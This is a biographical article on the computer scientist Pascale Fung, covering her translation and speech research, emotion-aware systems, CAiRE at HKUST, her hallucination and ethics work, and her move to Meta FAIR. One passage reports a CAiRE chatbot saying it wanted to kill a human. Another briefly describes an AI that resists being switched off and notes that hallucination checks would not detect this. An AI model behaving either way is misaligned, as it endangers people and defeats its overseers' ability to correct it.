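# Pascale Fung: Leadership of HKUST's Centre for AI Research and the Move to Meta FAIR

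## Who is Pascale Fung, and what did Fung work on before 2018?

Pascale Fung is a computer scientist who works on speech and on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. She is a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). She also co-founded the Paris company AMI Labs, where she is chief research and innovation officer.

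Fung's university biography lists a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University and periods of work or study at AT&T Bell Labs, the American research firm BBN, the French laboratory LIMSI, Kyoto University and École Centrale Paris. By 1997 she was publishing from HKUST. There she co-founded the Human Language Technology Center, and from 2018 to 2024 she directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE), an interdisciplinary centre that promotes "human-centric" AI. She advised Meta on responsible AI in 2022 and was a visiting researcher at Google in 2023. Her current web page also lists a past post as senior director of AI research at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. She next moved to AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs), which Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director, founded with her and others after he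 left Meta. It aims to build models that predict how a situation will change.

### Learning translations from text

When Fung began publishing, NLP was moving away from rules that linguists wrote by hand. In statistical NLP, a program counts how often words occur, separately and together, in a large body of text, and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. For translation, the counts came from parallel text, meaning a document together with its translation. If "health" keeps appearing in English sentences whose French counterparts contain "santé", the two words are probably translations of each other. Varma (2002), in *Identifying Word Translations in Parallel Corpora Using Measures of Association*, called such a corpus "the distillation of a human translator's expertise". The method required existing translations but no prior knowledge of either language.

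The standard source of parallel text was Hansard, the record of the Canadian Parliament in English and French. Few other language pairs had anything like it. The programs that matched the two halves of a text also relied on features of European languages. Some needed clear sentence boundaries, and others looked for shared strings of letters, as in "government" and "gouvernement", a method of little use between English and Chinese.

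In 1994 Fung, then at Columbia, and Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a method that needed no sentence boundaries or common alphabet. *K-vec* cuts each of the two texts into K pieces and gives every word a row of K digits, with a 1 for each piece that contains the word and a 0 for each of the others. A word and its translation should have similar rows. In a Hansard fragment of about 165,000 English words, "fisheries" occurs 19 times and "pêches" 21 times. With K set to 10, both words occur only in the third and ninth pieces, so their rows are identical.

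To score a pair, Fung and Church used mutual information, which compares how often two words share a piece with how often they would do so by chance:

log₂ [ P(both) / (P(English word) × P(French word)) ]

For "fisheries" and "pêches", all three probabilities are 0.2. The fraction is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5, five times the chance rate, and the score is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

This measure is unreliable for rare words, because two words that each occur once have a 1-in-K chance of landing in the same piece by accident, and they score very high when they do. Fung and Church therefore added a significance test, which a pair could pass only if the words shared at least three pieces. The test also rejected "fisheries" and "pêches" until they raised K to 100. When K is too large, however, a word and its translation start to fall in neighbouring pieces instead of the same one. They settled on a K equal to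 the square root of the size of the corpus.

The thirty best pairs from Hansard included "agriculteurs" with "farmers" and "bois" with "lumber". Half of the thirty were names, numbers or other words spelled the same in both languages, although the program did not use spelling. Some pairs were near misses, such as "essais" (tests) with "nuclear", presumably because the debates were about nuclear tests. Fung and Church called the result a "quick-and-dirty" lexicon, a starting point for more careful alignment.

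K-vec did worse on a Japanese software manual and on the debates of Hong Kong's legislature. If a translator leaves out a few pages, everything after the gap falls in the wrong piece. To handle this, Fung and McKeown (1994), in *Aligning Noisy Parallel Corpora Across Language Groups*, recorded the distances between a word's successive appearances instead of its absolute position. "Governor", at positions 2380, 2390, 2463 and 2565, becomes 10, 73, 102. They compared these sequences by dynamic time warping, a speech recognition technique that stretches one signal to fit another. Of the 42 best Chinese–English pairs, 32 were correct. A later overview, *A statistical view on bilingual lexicon extraction* (Fung, 1998), put the method's precision at 55 percent on a small corpus and 90 percent on a larger one.

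### Dropping the need for a translation

These methods still required a translated text, even if it was untidy. Fung's better-known work instead used comparable corpora, which are collections in two languages that cover similar subjects but are not translations of each other, such as two newspapers from the same city and month. A word's position in one newspaper doesn't help locate its translation in the other, so K-vec and its successor don't work on these collections.

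Even when two texts are not translations of each other, a word and its translation may appear near words with similar meanings. Fung (1995), in *Compiling Bilingual Lexicon Entries From a Non-Parallel English-Chinese Corpus*, used a coarse version of this idea, that a word with varied neighbours in one language should have a translation with varied neighbours in the other. Fung and Yee (1998) developed it more fully in *An IR Approach for Translating New Words from Nonparallel, Comparable Texts*. Their translation program's dictionary of 20,000 entries lacked *liougan*, the Chinese word for flu, which appeared often in the Hong Kong press in December 1997. To find a translation, they downloaded about three weeks of one English and one Chinese newspaper from the city.

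1. Collect the words that occur in the same sentences as the unknown Chinese word, and count them. Do the same for each English word that might be its translation.
2. Use the existing dictionary to match the two lists. Word pairs already in the dictionary, such as the Chinese and English words for "virus", act as bridges; Fung and Yee called them seed words.
3. Weight each seed word. Its count near the unknown word (term frequency) is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the word becomes more common in the whole newspaper (inverse document frequency): log(frequency of the commonest word / frequency of this word) + 1. "Hong Kong" appears near everything in a Hong Kong paper and so counts for less than "virus".
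4. Compare the two lists of weights, and rank the English candidates by similarity.

The basic similarity measure is the cosine. If cᵢ is the weight of seed word i for the Chinese word and eᵢ its weight for the English candidate, then

S = Σ(cᵢ × eᵢ) / √(Σcᵢ² × Σeᵢ²)

S is 0 when the two words share no seed words and 1 when their weights are proportional. Here is an example with invented numbers and only three seed words.

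| Seed word | Unknown Chinese word | Candidate "flu" | Candidate "Africa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| hospital | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| embassy | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For "flu", the top of the fraction is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24. The squared weights sum to 25 in each column, so the bottom is √(25 × 25) = 25, and S = 0.96. For "Africa", the top is 4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 9 and S = 0.36, so the program picks "flu". Doubling every number in one column would not change S, which is useful when one newspaper is much bigger than the other. In the real data, "virus" occurred 147 times near *liougan* and only 26 times near "flu".

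Counting shared context words alone would have been a weak guide. *Liougan* shared 233 context words with "flu" and 121 with "Africa", but "flu" had more context words overall, so the shares were closer, at 47 and 37 percent. With plain counts, the top candidate for *liougan* was the surname Lei. "Flu" moved into first place after Fung and Yee added the weighting of step 3 and a discount for seed words whose dictionary translation was doubtful. Their final measure multiplied two similarity scores together, and "flu" scored about four times as high on it as the runner-up, "poultry".

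The runner-up, "poultry", shows that the method finds words that belong to the same story, whether or not they are translations. The Chinese name for bird flu is literally "poultry flu". Ambiguity is a bigger problem. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program must first decide where words begin and end, and the character for the surname Lam can also be part of a word for forest. Rare words have too few neighbours to compare. Fung and Yee excluded ambiguous and rare words before the wider test, so their results come from the easier cases. Six Chinese words had the right translation ranked first, and nearly all the unambiguous ones had it in the top hundred. Fung and Yee judged the precision good and the recall (the share of all translations that the method finds) low.

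A harder trial the year before better shows how far this was from producing a working dictionary. In *Finding Terminology Translations from Non-parallel Corpora*, Fung and McKeown (1997) tried to translate 19 Japanese terms using 1,416 seed words and text from *The Wall Street Journal* and the Japanese *Nikkei Financial News*, which share few topics. The program's first-ranked candidate was right for 10 terms when it had only 19 English terms to choose from, and for 4 when it had 312. It did much better as an aid to people. Three Chinese speakers, who could recognise most of the Japanese terms from the characters, translated about 8 of the 19 unaided and about 18 with the program's top twenty suggestions. That gain probably overstates the program's usefulness, since the pool of suggestions always contained the right answer, which a working translator cannot count on.

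Fung and Yee described their algorithm as the first to produce a bilingual lexicon of this kind, "albeit small", from a comparable corpus. They also credited the German researcher Reinhard Rapp, who had argued in 1995 that associations between words carry over from one language to another. Rapp and Fung later edited a book on comparable corpora with Serge Sharoff and Pierre Zweigenbaum.

### Speech and the Human Language Technology Center

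This work was based at HKUST's Human Language Technology Center (HLTC), which seven members of the electrical engineering and computer science departments formed in the university's early years. Biographies differ on who founded it. Fung's lists her as co-founder, while CogX's *De Kai*, a speaker profile, lists her colleague De Kai (Dekai Wu) as founder. The center's own *About HLTC*, last updated in 2003, names both in a core group of seven and singles out neither.

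The group wanted to bring Chinese speech technology up to the level that English and other European languages had reached. Researchers had English speech databases and were beginning to get Mandarin ones, but had hardly any for Cantonese, so the centre planned to record its own. Pitch was also a problem, because a change of pitch can change the word in Chinese, while a recogniser for English can mostly ignore it. People in Hong Kong also use English words inside Cantonese sentences. Switching between two separate recognisers in mid-sentence looked inefficient, so the group asked whether one set of sound units could serve Cantonese, Mandarin and English together.

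Accents raised a similar data problem. A system trained on American speakers does badly with Hong Kong English, and recording a new database for each accent is slow and expensive. The centre proposed adjusting an existing system using the pronunciation rules of the speaker's first language. The joint research plan does not attribute ideas to individual members of the seven, but Fung's publication list shows that she pursued the question, with a 2007 chapter on recognising spontaneous and accented Mandarin. She was also founding director of the HKUST branch of InterACT, which O'Reilly's *Pascale Fung* describes as a joint research and education centre with Carnegie Mellon, Karlsruhe and Waseda universities.

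### Machines that recognise emotion

Fung dates her interest in emotion to about 2009, when her group built a Chinese voice assistant for phones. She noticed that users reacted emotionally to the assistant and grew frustrated when it misunderstood them. She described this in *How to Build an Empathetic Robot*, published in Scientific American in November 2015, where she called the assistant "the first Chinese equivalent of Siri".

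The article's central idea is an "empathy module", software that estimates a speaker's emotional state from facial expression, the sound of the voice and the meaning of the words, then selects a response. For the voice, Fung's group asked HKUST students twelve increasingly stressful questions in English, Mandarin and Cantonese. After about ten hours of recordings, the program recognised stress correctly 70 percent of the time, which Fung compares to human listeners. She does not say how often guessing would have been right, so the figure is hard to judge. The speakers were also all students at one university.

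A second team collected 5,000 pieces of music, a few hundred of which musicologists had already sorted into 14 moods, and extracted about 1,000 acoustic measurements from each piece. It then trained 14 classifiers, one per mood, and retrained the weakest in every round. Fung and former students started a company, Ivo Technologies, to sell a home device based on the results, which would adjust music and lighting to suit the user's mood.

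Sarcasm illustrates why she wanted to analyze sound and meaning together. When someone sighs "I'm so glad I have to work all weekend", the tone doesn't match the cheerful words, and a program that measures both can use the mismatch to estimate how likely the speaker is to mean the opposite.

In 2015 the laboratory combined these parts in a prototype, Zara the Supergirl, a cartoon character on a screen. The software guessed the user's gender and ethnicity from a webcam image, chose a language, asked questions such as "What is your earliest memory?" and guessed the user's personality after five minutes. HKUST reported a positive reception when Zara was shown at the World Economic Forum that September. Fung was more guarded, saying that Zara's replies "mimic empathy". Zara's knowledge of people came entirely from conversations with graduate students in Fung's laboratory. The article gives no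 error rates for any of Zara's guesses.

In a later post for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Fung reported that some readers objected to the whole project because they felt that emotions are what make people human, and that robots should not have them or take over caring work that humans do well. The 2015 article does not always separate recognising an emotion from having one. It says machines will "share" human emotion, then describes software that classifies signals. In *Can You Code Empathy?*, a 2022 Carnegie Council interview, Fung made a firmer distinction, saying that engineers can make machines seem more human but cannot easily, or even responsibly, encode the capacity to question one's own existence.

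### Fellowships and public roles

Four professional societies have elected Fung a fellow, a rank they reserve for members with a substantial record.

| Society | Year | From the citation |
|---|---|---|
| International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) | 2015 | "spoken language human-machine interactions" |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | 2015 | "contributions to human-machine interactions" |
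| Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | 2020 | "statistical NLP, comparable corpora", and systems that "empathize with humans" |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 2022 | "conversational AI" and "ethical AI principles and algorithms" |

ISCA, the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2015) and ACL each published their own lists of fellows. AAAI, the last of the four, elected Fung in 2022 and chose only ten fellows that year, according to HKUST's *Prof. Pascale FUNG Elected a 2022 Fellow of Association for the Advancement*. Fung's translation work from the 1990s was first mentioned in 2020, well after the work on speech.

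Fung's public roles began shortly after Zara. Since 2016 she has sat on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils, expert groups that advise the Forum on emerging issues. From 2017 she represented HKUST at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, universities and civil society groups develop guidance on using AI responsibly. She joined an IEEE working group that drafts a recommended practice for how organisations should govern their AI, and the expert network of the United Nations advisory body set up to propose international arrangements for AI governance. She also advised a research project on AI for social good run by the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, Google and an association of Pacific Rim universities. Her biography lists these memberships but does not credit her with any particular recommendation or text.

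Fung was president of SIGDAT, the ACL group for data-driven methods in NLP. From 2020 to 2022 she was also one of the founding editors-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, which lets authors submit a paper for review once and then take the reviews to a conference.

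## What was CAiRE, and what did it produce under Fung?

HKUST opened the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) on 21 September 2018, with Fung as founding director, and called it the first centre of its kind at a Hong Kong university. More than sixty managers and professionals from companies such as JP Morgan, HSBC, Alibaba and Baidu attended the ceremony, where Fung said that AI raised "many near-term social issues regarding the safety, transparency, and security" of the technology. She told the South China Morning Post that AI "cannot be just western style and it's certainly not just Chinese style". Because Hong Kong works in English, Mandarin and Cantonese, she thought it could build AI for both English-speaking and Chinese-speaking markets and be a leading innovation centre by 2030, as Leung reported in *Trilingual Hong Kong perfectly placed for artificial intelligence innovation*.

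### The centre as an institution

CAiRE's stated mission was "Human-Centric AI Research for the Betterment of Humanity and Society". Its participants were to come from all four HKUST schools (engineering, science, business and management, humanities and social science) and from the university's Institute of Public Policy. The research plan in CAiRE's *Introduction* covers core technology such as speech processing and machine translation, applications in fields like healthcare and the arts, policy, ethics training for engineers, and ways to measure the benefits and safety of AI systems.

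Fung had two associate directors. Kellee Tsai, a political scientist known for research on informal finance in China, had become dean of humanities and social science two months before the launch. Qifeng Chen was an assistant professor of computer science who had finished a Stanford doctorate in 2017. Members of the Executive Committee came from every school, though those from engineering and computing outnumbered the rest. The Advisory Board included Yann LeCun, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Baidu's chief technology officer Haifeng Wang and the artist Xu Bing.

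CAiRE's overall budget and headcount are unclear. Its website gives neither, though it lists projects, several with grant codes. They include a "virtual therapist" to detect negative emotion in elderly people (2019 to 2023), a study of medical records for dementia and cancer, an in-car assistant, and Nora, a companion chatbot for people in a Hong Kong quarantine hotel. One project on emotion in human-robot interaction began in April 2017, well over a year before the centre opened, so CAiRE took over at least some of the listed work. Tsai and two colleagues received a separate award of HK$1,000,000 to compare Eastern and Western AI governance. HKUST's public policy newsletter for autumn 2023 records the award without mentioning CAiRE, although all three belonged to the centre's AI Ethics and Governance Lab.

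Tsai founded that lab, which is the clearest example of CAiRE doing work that Fung's own group would not have done anyway. Its members include economists, psychologists and philosophers. Tsai told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in May 2023 that they had compiled a database of national AI strategies and were studying principles written in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which English-language debate tends to miss. Tsai also said CAiRE was the first Asian member of the Partnership on AI. As the centre's director, Fung signed the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI.

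Fung and her students and collaborators wrote CAiRE's best-known technical papers, usually with Fung as last or senior author, and listed the centre as their affiliation. The papers continue the work on language and emotion that she had been doing at HKUST for two decades. Crediting them to a four-school institution would overstate its role, since they might well have appeared without it.

### An empathetic chatbot

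The group named one of its first systems after the centre. *CAiRE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) described a chatbot meant to recognise what a user feels and reply accordingly. It was a single neural network, whereas Zara, Fung's cartoon character of 2015, had combined separate programs for separate jobs. All seven authors belonged to the centre, and four of them, including Fung, also listed a company called EMOS Technologies.

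Lin and colleagues started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had learned to predict text by training on over 7,000 unpublished books. They trained it further on casual conversations between people with assigned personas, then on 25,000 conversations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions, in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. They also gave the chatbot a persona, with lines such as "i am a good friend of humans".

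In the last stage the model learned three things at once:

L = αL_L + L_S + L_E

L is the total error to be reduced in training. L_L measures how badly the model predicts the words of the human reply, and α sets the weight of that term. L_S measures how often the model fails to tell the real reply from one from another conversation. L_E is its error in naming the speaker's emotion. Because the same network does all three tasks, what it learns about emotion can also affect what it writes.

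| Measure | Best earlier model | CAiRE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.05 | 13.32 |
| Average BLEU (higher is better) | 6.83 | 7.03 |
| Emotion accuracy | not given | 51.6% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A score of 13.32 means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 13 equally likely pieces. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a reply shares with the human one. Perplexity improved a lot, but BLEU barely improved. Guessing among 32 emotions would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so 51.6 percent accuracy is respectable, but Lin and colleagues claimed the state of the art in emotion detection without giving a competing figure. They also didn't ask people whether the replies felt empathetic, which perplexity doesn't measure.

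After Fung presented the chatbot in a keynote talk at the 2019 ACL conference, the group put it online, and more than 500 people used it in a week. Some reported unethical replies. When asked whether it would kill a human, the chatbot could answer "yes, I want!" The model was only continuing the conversation in a plausible way, and nothing in its training had marked that reply as bad.

The group had put a button next to each of the chatbot's replies so users could write a better one. It then trained the model on these corrections, a method called imitation learning. Lin and colleagues reported that this "can greatly reduce unethical responses", but gave no count of such responses before or after the training. They described no safeguard against users who might teach the chatbot worse replies.

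### Language resources for Indonesia

English had plenty of data for a chatbot like this one, but Indonesian, with more than 190 million speakers, had little that researchers could use. *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020), written by eleven researchers from six institutions, including Fung, was meant to address this shortage. It introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing systems, with twelve tasks. Some require one label for a whole sentence, such as whether a review is positive. Others require a label for every word, for instance to pick out names.

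A benchmark alone would have helped only people who already had a model, so the team also collected Indo4B, about four billion words from social media, blogs, news and other websites, and used it to train IndoBERT. Models of this type learn by predicting words hidden from a sentence, which needs no human annotation. Researchers can then adapt them to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples than they would need to train a model from scratch.

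Others soon built on this work. *IndoNLI* (2021) added about 18,000 sentence pairs for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and evaluated IndoNLU's Indonesian models on them. The paper still described research on Indonesian as under-resourced. Indonesia also has more than 700 local languages, most with far less digital text than Indonesian.

For *NusaCrowd*, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2022), a large group that again included Fung, asked researchers to contribute existing datasets, some of which had never been public. They gathered 137 datasets and wrote 118 data loaders, short programs that convert each dataset to a common format. They used the collection to test models on Indonesian and local languages without first training them on the tasks, and to build a speech recognition benchmark across several of the languages. The project was less inventive than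 Fung's attempts in the 1990s to learn translations from unmatched newspapers, but it addressed the same shortage of data, and datasets that anyone can load quickly are probably more useful than a clever method that few people can rerun.

### Hallucination and its two kinds

By 2022, language models wrote fluently enough that their mistakes had become hard to spot. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on one kind of mistake, hallucination, in which a model produces text that its source does not support. Researchers had mostly studied the problem separately in summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation, image description and turning data into prose. The survey brought together research from these six fields and gave them a shared vocabulary.

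Its main distinction is between two ways an output can depart from its source. Suppose a program has to summarise a news article reporting that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

- An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. The summary puts the approval in 2021.
- An *extrinsic* hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. The summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention.

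The extrinsic statement may well be true, so "hallucination" in this vocabulary does not mean falsehood. A summary can be unfaithful to its article but correct about the world, or it can faithfully repeat the article's error. Which failure matters more depends on how the summary will be used. For example, a doctor who wants a summary of a patient's notes doesn't want true facts about another patient.

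The two kinds also require different checks. A program can look for intrinsic errors by testing whether the output contradicts the source, the same task that IndoNLI sets for pairs of Indonesian sentences. Checking an extrinsic statement requires information from outside the source. Ji and colleagues reviewed automatic measures for both kinds, as well as remedies such as cleaning the training data, since a model trained on summaries with unsupported facts will learn to add its own.

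The scheme fits less well when there is no source document. If someone asks a chatbot a general-knowledge question, the chatbot can contradict the question or its own earlier answers, but almost everything else it says is extrinsic by definition. The survey came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT made it usual to ask questions without a source document. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites at least eight other reviews of hallucination from 2023 onwards, along with a 2023 paper from Fung's group on reducing it in dialogue. Fung returned to the subject at Meta.

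### Testing ChatGPT in its first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a technical paper. In February 2023 Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, with Fung as last author, published one of the first broad tests of it, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. According to *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023), the evaluation used 23 public datasets covering eight common language tasks, plus new tests involving images.

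ChatGPT beat earlier large models on most tasks when neither was given examples first, and sometimes beat systems trained specially for the task. It was weaker at reasoning, averaging about 63 percent accuracy over ten categories, and Bang and colleagues called it an unreliable reasoner. It did better at deduction (all swans here are white, this is one of them, so it is white) than at induction, which means inferring a general rule from cases. It also had trouble reasoning about space, time and mathematics, and with multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born. The average is only a rough guide, because it depends on which tests were included and how hard they were.

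The paper drew on the group's earlier work. In its tests, ChatGPT's hallucinations were often extrinsic, because the model answered from what it had learned in training and had no database to consult. ChatGPT also understood languages in non-Latin scripts better than it could write them. Follow-up instructions improved its output by 8 percent on a standard score for summaries and 2 percent on one for translations.

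The strongest models of late 2026 do research-level mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the scores show how one early product performed, not what language models can do.

### Chinese and European principles

Fung also worked on AI ethics. By 2021, governments, companies and other bodies had written more than 160 sets of AI principles, according to CAiRE's *News & Events*, and many of them used the same words. In *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2022), Fung and Hubert Etienne, a researcher in AI ethics, asked whether principles with the same wording also shared the same ethics. They compared one Chinese document, by a national expert committee on AI governance, with one from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

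Both documents call for fairness, privacy, and systems that people can understand and control. Yet Fung and Etienne argued that the two differ in their whole approach to ethics, and that even a word like "privacy" can mean different things in China and Europe. Harmony is a central aim of the Chinese text, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found its idea of "human-machine harmony" unique among human-centred AI principles. Tsai similarly contrasted a European tradition of individual rights with a Confucian emphasis on communal welfare and shared responsibility.

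A second contrast came from fiction. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021), a popular version of the argument, says that robots are "pets and companions" in the Chinese vision, while Western media, influenced by films like *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, tend to show them rebelling.

Fung and Etienne found common ground in science. Around 1919, Chinese reformers who wanted to import the scientific method from Europe nicknamed it "Mr. Science." AI researchers in China and Europe now train in that tradition and read each other's work. Fung and Etienne thought this was a better basis for practical cooperation than a search for one universal ethics.

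The comparison has an obvious weakness, since a government or company can publish a principle on privacy and then ignore it. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, called the Chinese text the most official statement of the country's approach to AI ethics, but put it under the heading "lofty principles, conflicting incentives". Tsai said in 2023 that many AI rules were still statements of principle, and that even with real laws one has to look at how well governments enforce them. Her example was a Chinese draft rule on personal data in AI training, whose maximum fine of about $14,500 would hardly trouble a large technology company.

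It is also risky to attribute a committee's wording to Confucian thought. The drafters had political instructions and deadlines, and two documents are a small sample of two civilisations. Tsai noted that China regulates AI more densely than its neighbours do, and that Japan has long seen robots as possible allies, so "Eastern" ethics is hardly uniform. None of this refutes Fung and Etienne's narrower point that negotiators who agree on the word "privacy" but mean different things by it will discover the difference later, at a worse time. But learning how China and Europe treat AI in practice would require comparing enforcement, court cases and deployed systems.

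### What this had to do with AI safety

Safety was part of CAiRE's plan from the start, meaning problems that AI systems were already causing or soon would. The technical papers dealt with false, unsupported or offensive output, and the ethics work dealt with values and governance. This work bears fairly directly on AI safety, because people can't supervise a system well if they can't tell which of its statements to believe, and a model that agrees to kill someone has not learned a rule that any safe assistant needs.

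Loss of control is a different problem, in which a system is capable enough to pursue goals that its operators did not intend and can no longer correct. A hallucination test can catch an unsupported sentence but will not detect such a goal, since a model could be accurate about everything and still resist being switched off. The group's correction button also relied on users recognising a bad answer. They could do that with "yes, I want!" but would be less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a long piece of computer code.

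No title in the 2020 to 2026 publication list of CAiRE's *AI Ethics and Governance Lab* mentions loss of control over AI, AI takeover or human extinction. The nearest entries concern bias in how models align with human values, safeguards for chatbots that talk to elderly people, and "AI risk bonds", a market-based proposal for handling liability. Titles are weak evidence, and the list covers the lab's members rather than Fung's own group, so it does not show that CAiRE ignored the subject. The centre's advisory board included Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could escape human control.

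LeCun, a member of the same board, is one of the best-known critics of that view. Fung hosted him for an online conversation in April 2023, and he came to Hong Kong to give the keynote on 18 November at *AI New Horizons 2023*, a symposium that HKUST ran with an association of academicians from the region. Fung co-chaired the symposium, and the speakers also included Kathleen McKeown, her co-author from the 1990s, and researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance and China Mobile.

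According to HKUST's account of the day, LeCun said that human-level AI was years or decades away and that robots would not take over the world. He argued for "objective-driven" AI and for JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a design in which a model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. He also wanted AI platforms to be open source, because people would use them for so much of their contact with the digital world.

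A discussion with LeCun and Harry Shum, the chairman of HKUST's council, followed. Shum agreed that open source was good but doubted that whichever company was ahead would want it. Fung asked how universities and industry should work together, and both men called for more collaboration.

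## When did Fung move to Meta, and what happened to CAiRE?

Fung had joined FAIR in Paris by 15 October 2024, most likely that summer or early autumn. She kept her chair at HKUST but stopped directing CAiRE the same year. HKUST does not appear to have announced a successor, and it is unclear how much of the centre is still active.

### Dating the move

Fung had already worked for Meta in 2022 as Distinguished Consultant on Responsible AI, according to her HKUST page, *Professor Pascale Fung*. In 2023 she was a Visiting Faculty Researcher at Google. She remained director of CAiRE through both years, and the November 2023 symposium programme on CAiRE's home page still listed her as director. Her HKUST page lists the directorship as ending in 2024 but doesn't include the month.

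The affiliations on her papers help narrow this down. Two 2024 papers by Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* (February) and *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* (May), list her only at HKUST, as does *Belief Revision* (June) by Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (July), by Ji, Chen and colleagues, gives CAiRE as the affiliation of all seven authors and includes Fung's HKUST email address.

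The first dated sign of Fung's new job is the announcement of a public talk in New York on 15 October. The announcement, NYU Abu Dhabi Institute's *AI and the Future of Humans and Machines* (2024), listed her as "Senior Director of AI Research, Meta/FAIR Paris".

The October date is fairly reliable, because organisers normally get a speaker's current title from the speaker. The July date is less so, because authors usually credit the institution where they did the research, even if they have since moved, and the work behind a July paper may have ended months earlier. Fung could therefore have started at FAIR before July.

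### Why the sources disagree

An organisation chart of AMI Labs on a French Tech Journal site gives quite different dates, listing Fung as a senior director at FAIR from 2022 to 2024. The end date is almost certainly wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) listed her at both Meta FAIR and HKUST in March 2025, as did *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) a month later. Affiliations can outlast a job, but company email addresses usually don't, and *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) still gave a Meta email address for her in a version dated 2 September 2025.

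The start date is also doubtful, since it would make Fung a senior director at Meta while she was a visiting researcher at Google. The timeline's compiler may have merged the 2022 consultancy with the later post. The same timeline lists her at HKUST from 1993 but lists her doctorate at Columbia as finished in 1994.

Other sources are wrong because they reuse old text. The speaker page for the 2024 edition of WAICF, an AI festival in Cannes, described Fung as the director of the "newly established" CAiRE, which was by then more than five years old. A profile by GESDA, a science and diplomacy foundation in Geneva, has "Meta-FAIR" and "2025" in its heading, but the biography underneath still lists her as CAiRE's director. The speaker page of AI Week, an Italian conference, still listed her as director in May 2026. Even Fung's HKUST page has the title "Director" at the top but gives an end date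 for the directorship further down.

### The HKUST chair and the reasons for the move

Fung kept her HKUST professorship when she moved to Paris. *Fung Pascale*, a profile from the French chamber of commerce in Hong Kong (FCCIHK), describes her as a senior director at Meta and a chair professor at HKUST, "currently based in Meta-FAIR in Paris". The profile mentions a 2024 Forbes list, so it dates from that year or later. The World Economic Forum's profile lists the same chair alongside her post at AMI Labs, so she also kept it when she left Meta. None of these biographies explains the arrangement, such as whether she took leave from HKUST or continued teaching.

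Fung does not appear to have said publicly why she joined Meta. Her newer personal page gives only the job title. Rise of AI's conference biography, *Pascale Fung, PhD*, adds that she led research on AI agents and "physical and mental world modeling". She knew the company through the consultancy, and she knew LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, through CAiRE's advisory board. Those contacts don't establish who approached whom, or whether she wanted to leave the centre.

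### The Hong Kong group in 2024

Fung's group in Hong Kong was still publishing steadily in the months before she was first listed as being at Meta. In the July paper, Ji, Chen and colleagues returned to hallucination, the subject of the group's 2022 survey, and asked whether a hallucination can be predicted before a model starts its answer.

When a language model processes a question, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Ji and colleagues took the activations at the end of the question and trained a second, much smaller network to predict from them whether the answer would be sound. For training examples, they had Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, respond to queries from more than 700 datasets in 15 categories, such as translation and summarisation. They scored each answer on three automatic measures, and labelled it sound if it did well on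 all three or a hallucination if it did badly on all three.

The small network was right 84 percent of the time on average. Asking Llama2 directly whether it could answer the question worked much worse, because its answer was nearly always yes. The prediction took 0.05 seconds, while writing an answer took more than three, so a system could use the prediction as an early warning and look up the facts before answering.

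The 84 percent figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the labelling rule covered only answers on which the three measures agreed, which are likely the clearer cases. The method also transferred poorly between tasks. A network trained on translation was right 74 percent of the time on translation datasets it had not seen, but only 37.5 percent on question answering. It seems to detect signs of trouble in one kind of task, not a general signal that the model lacks knowledge.

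A month earlier, Wilie and colleagues had tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. They adapted an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had run on people in 1989. One of their examples starts with two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

It follows that she will study late in the library. Most people become less sure when they read a third premise, "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library," because the library might be closed. The expected answer then changes to "she may or may not". If the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the expected answer stays the same, because the essay is still reason enough. The dataset has 1,074 items in which the model should revise its answer and 670 in which it should not.

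Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, and most did poorly. The models that were better at revising their answers often revised them when they shouldn't have, which suggests they were reacting more to the presence of a new premise than to its meaning. Better prompts did not help much.

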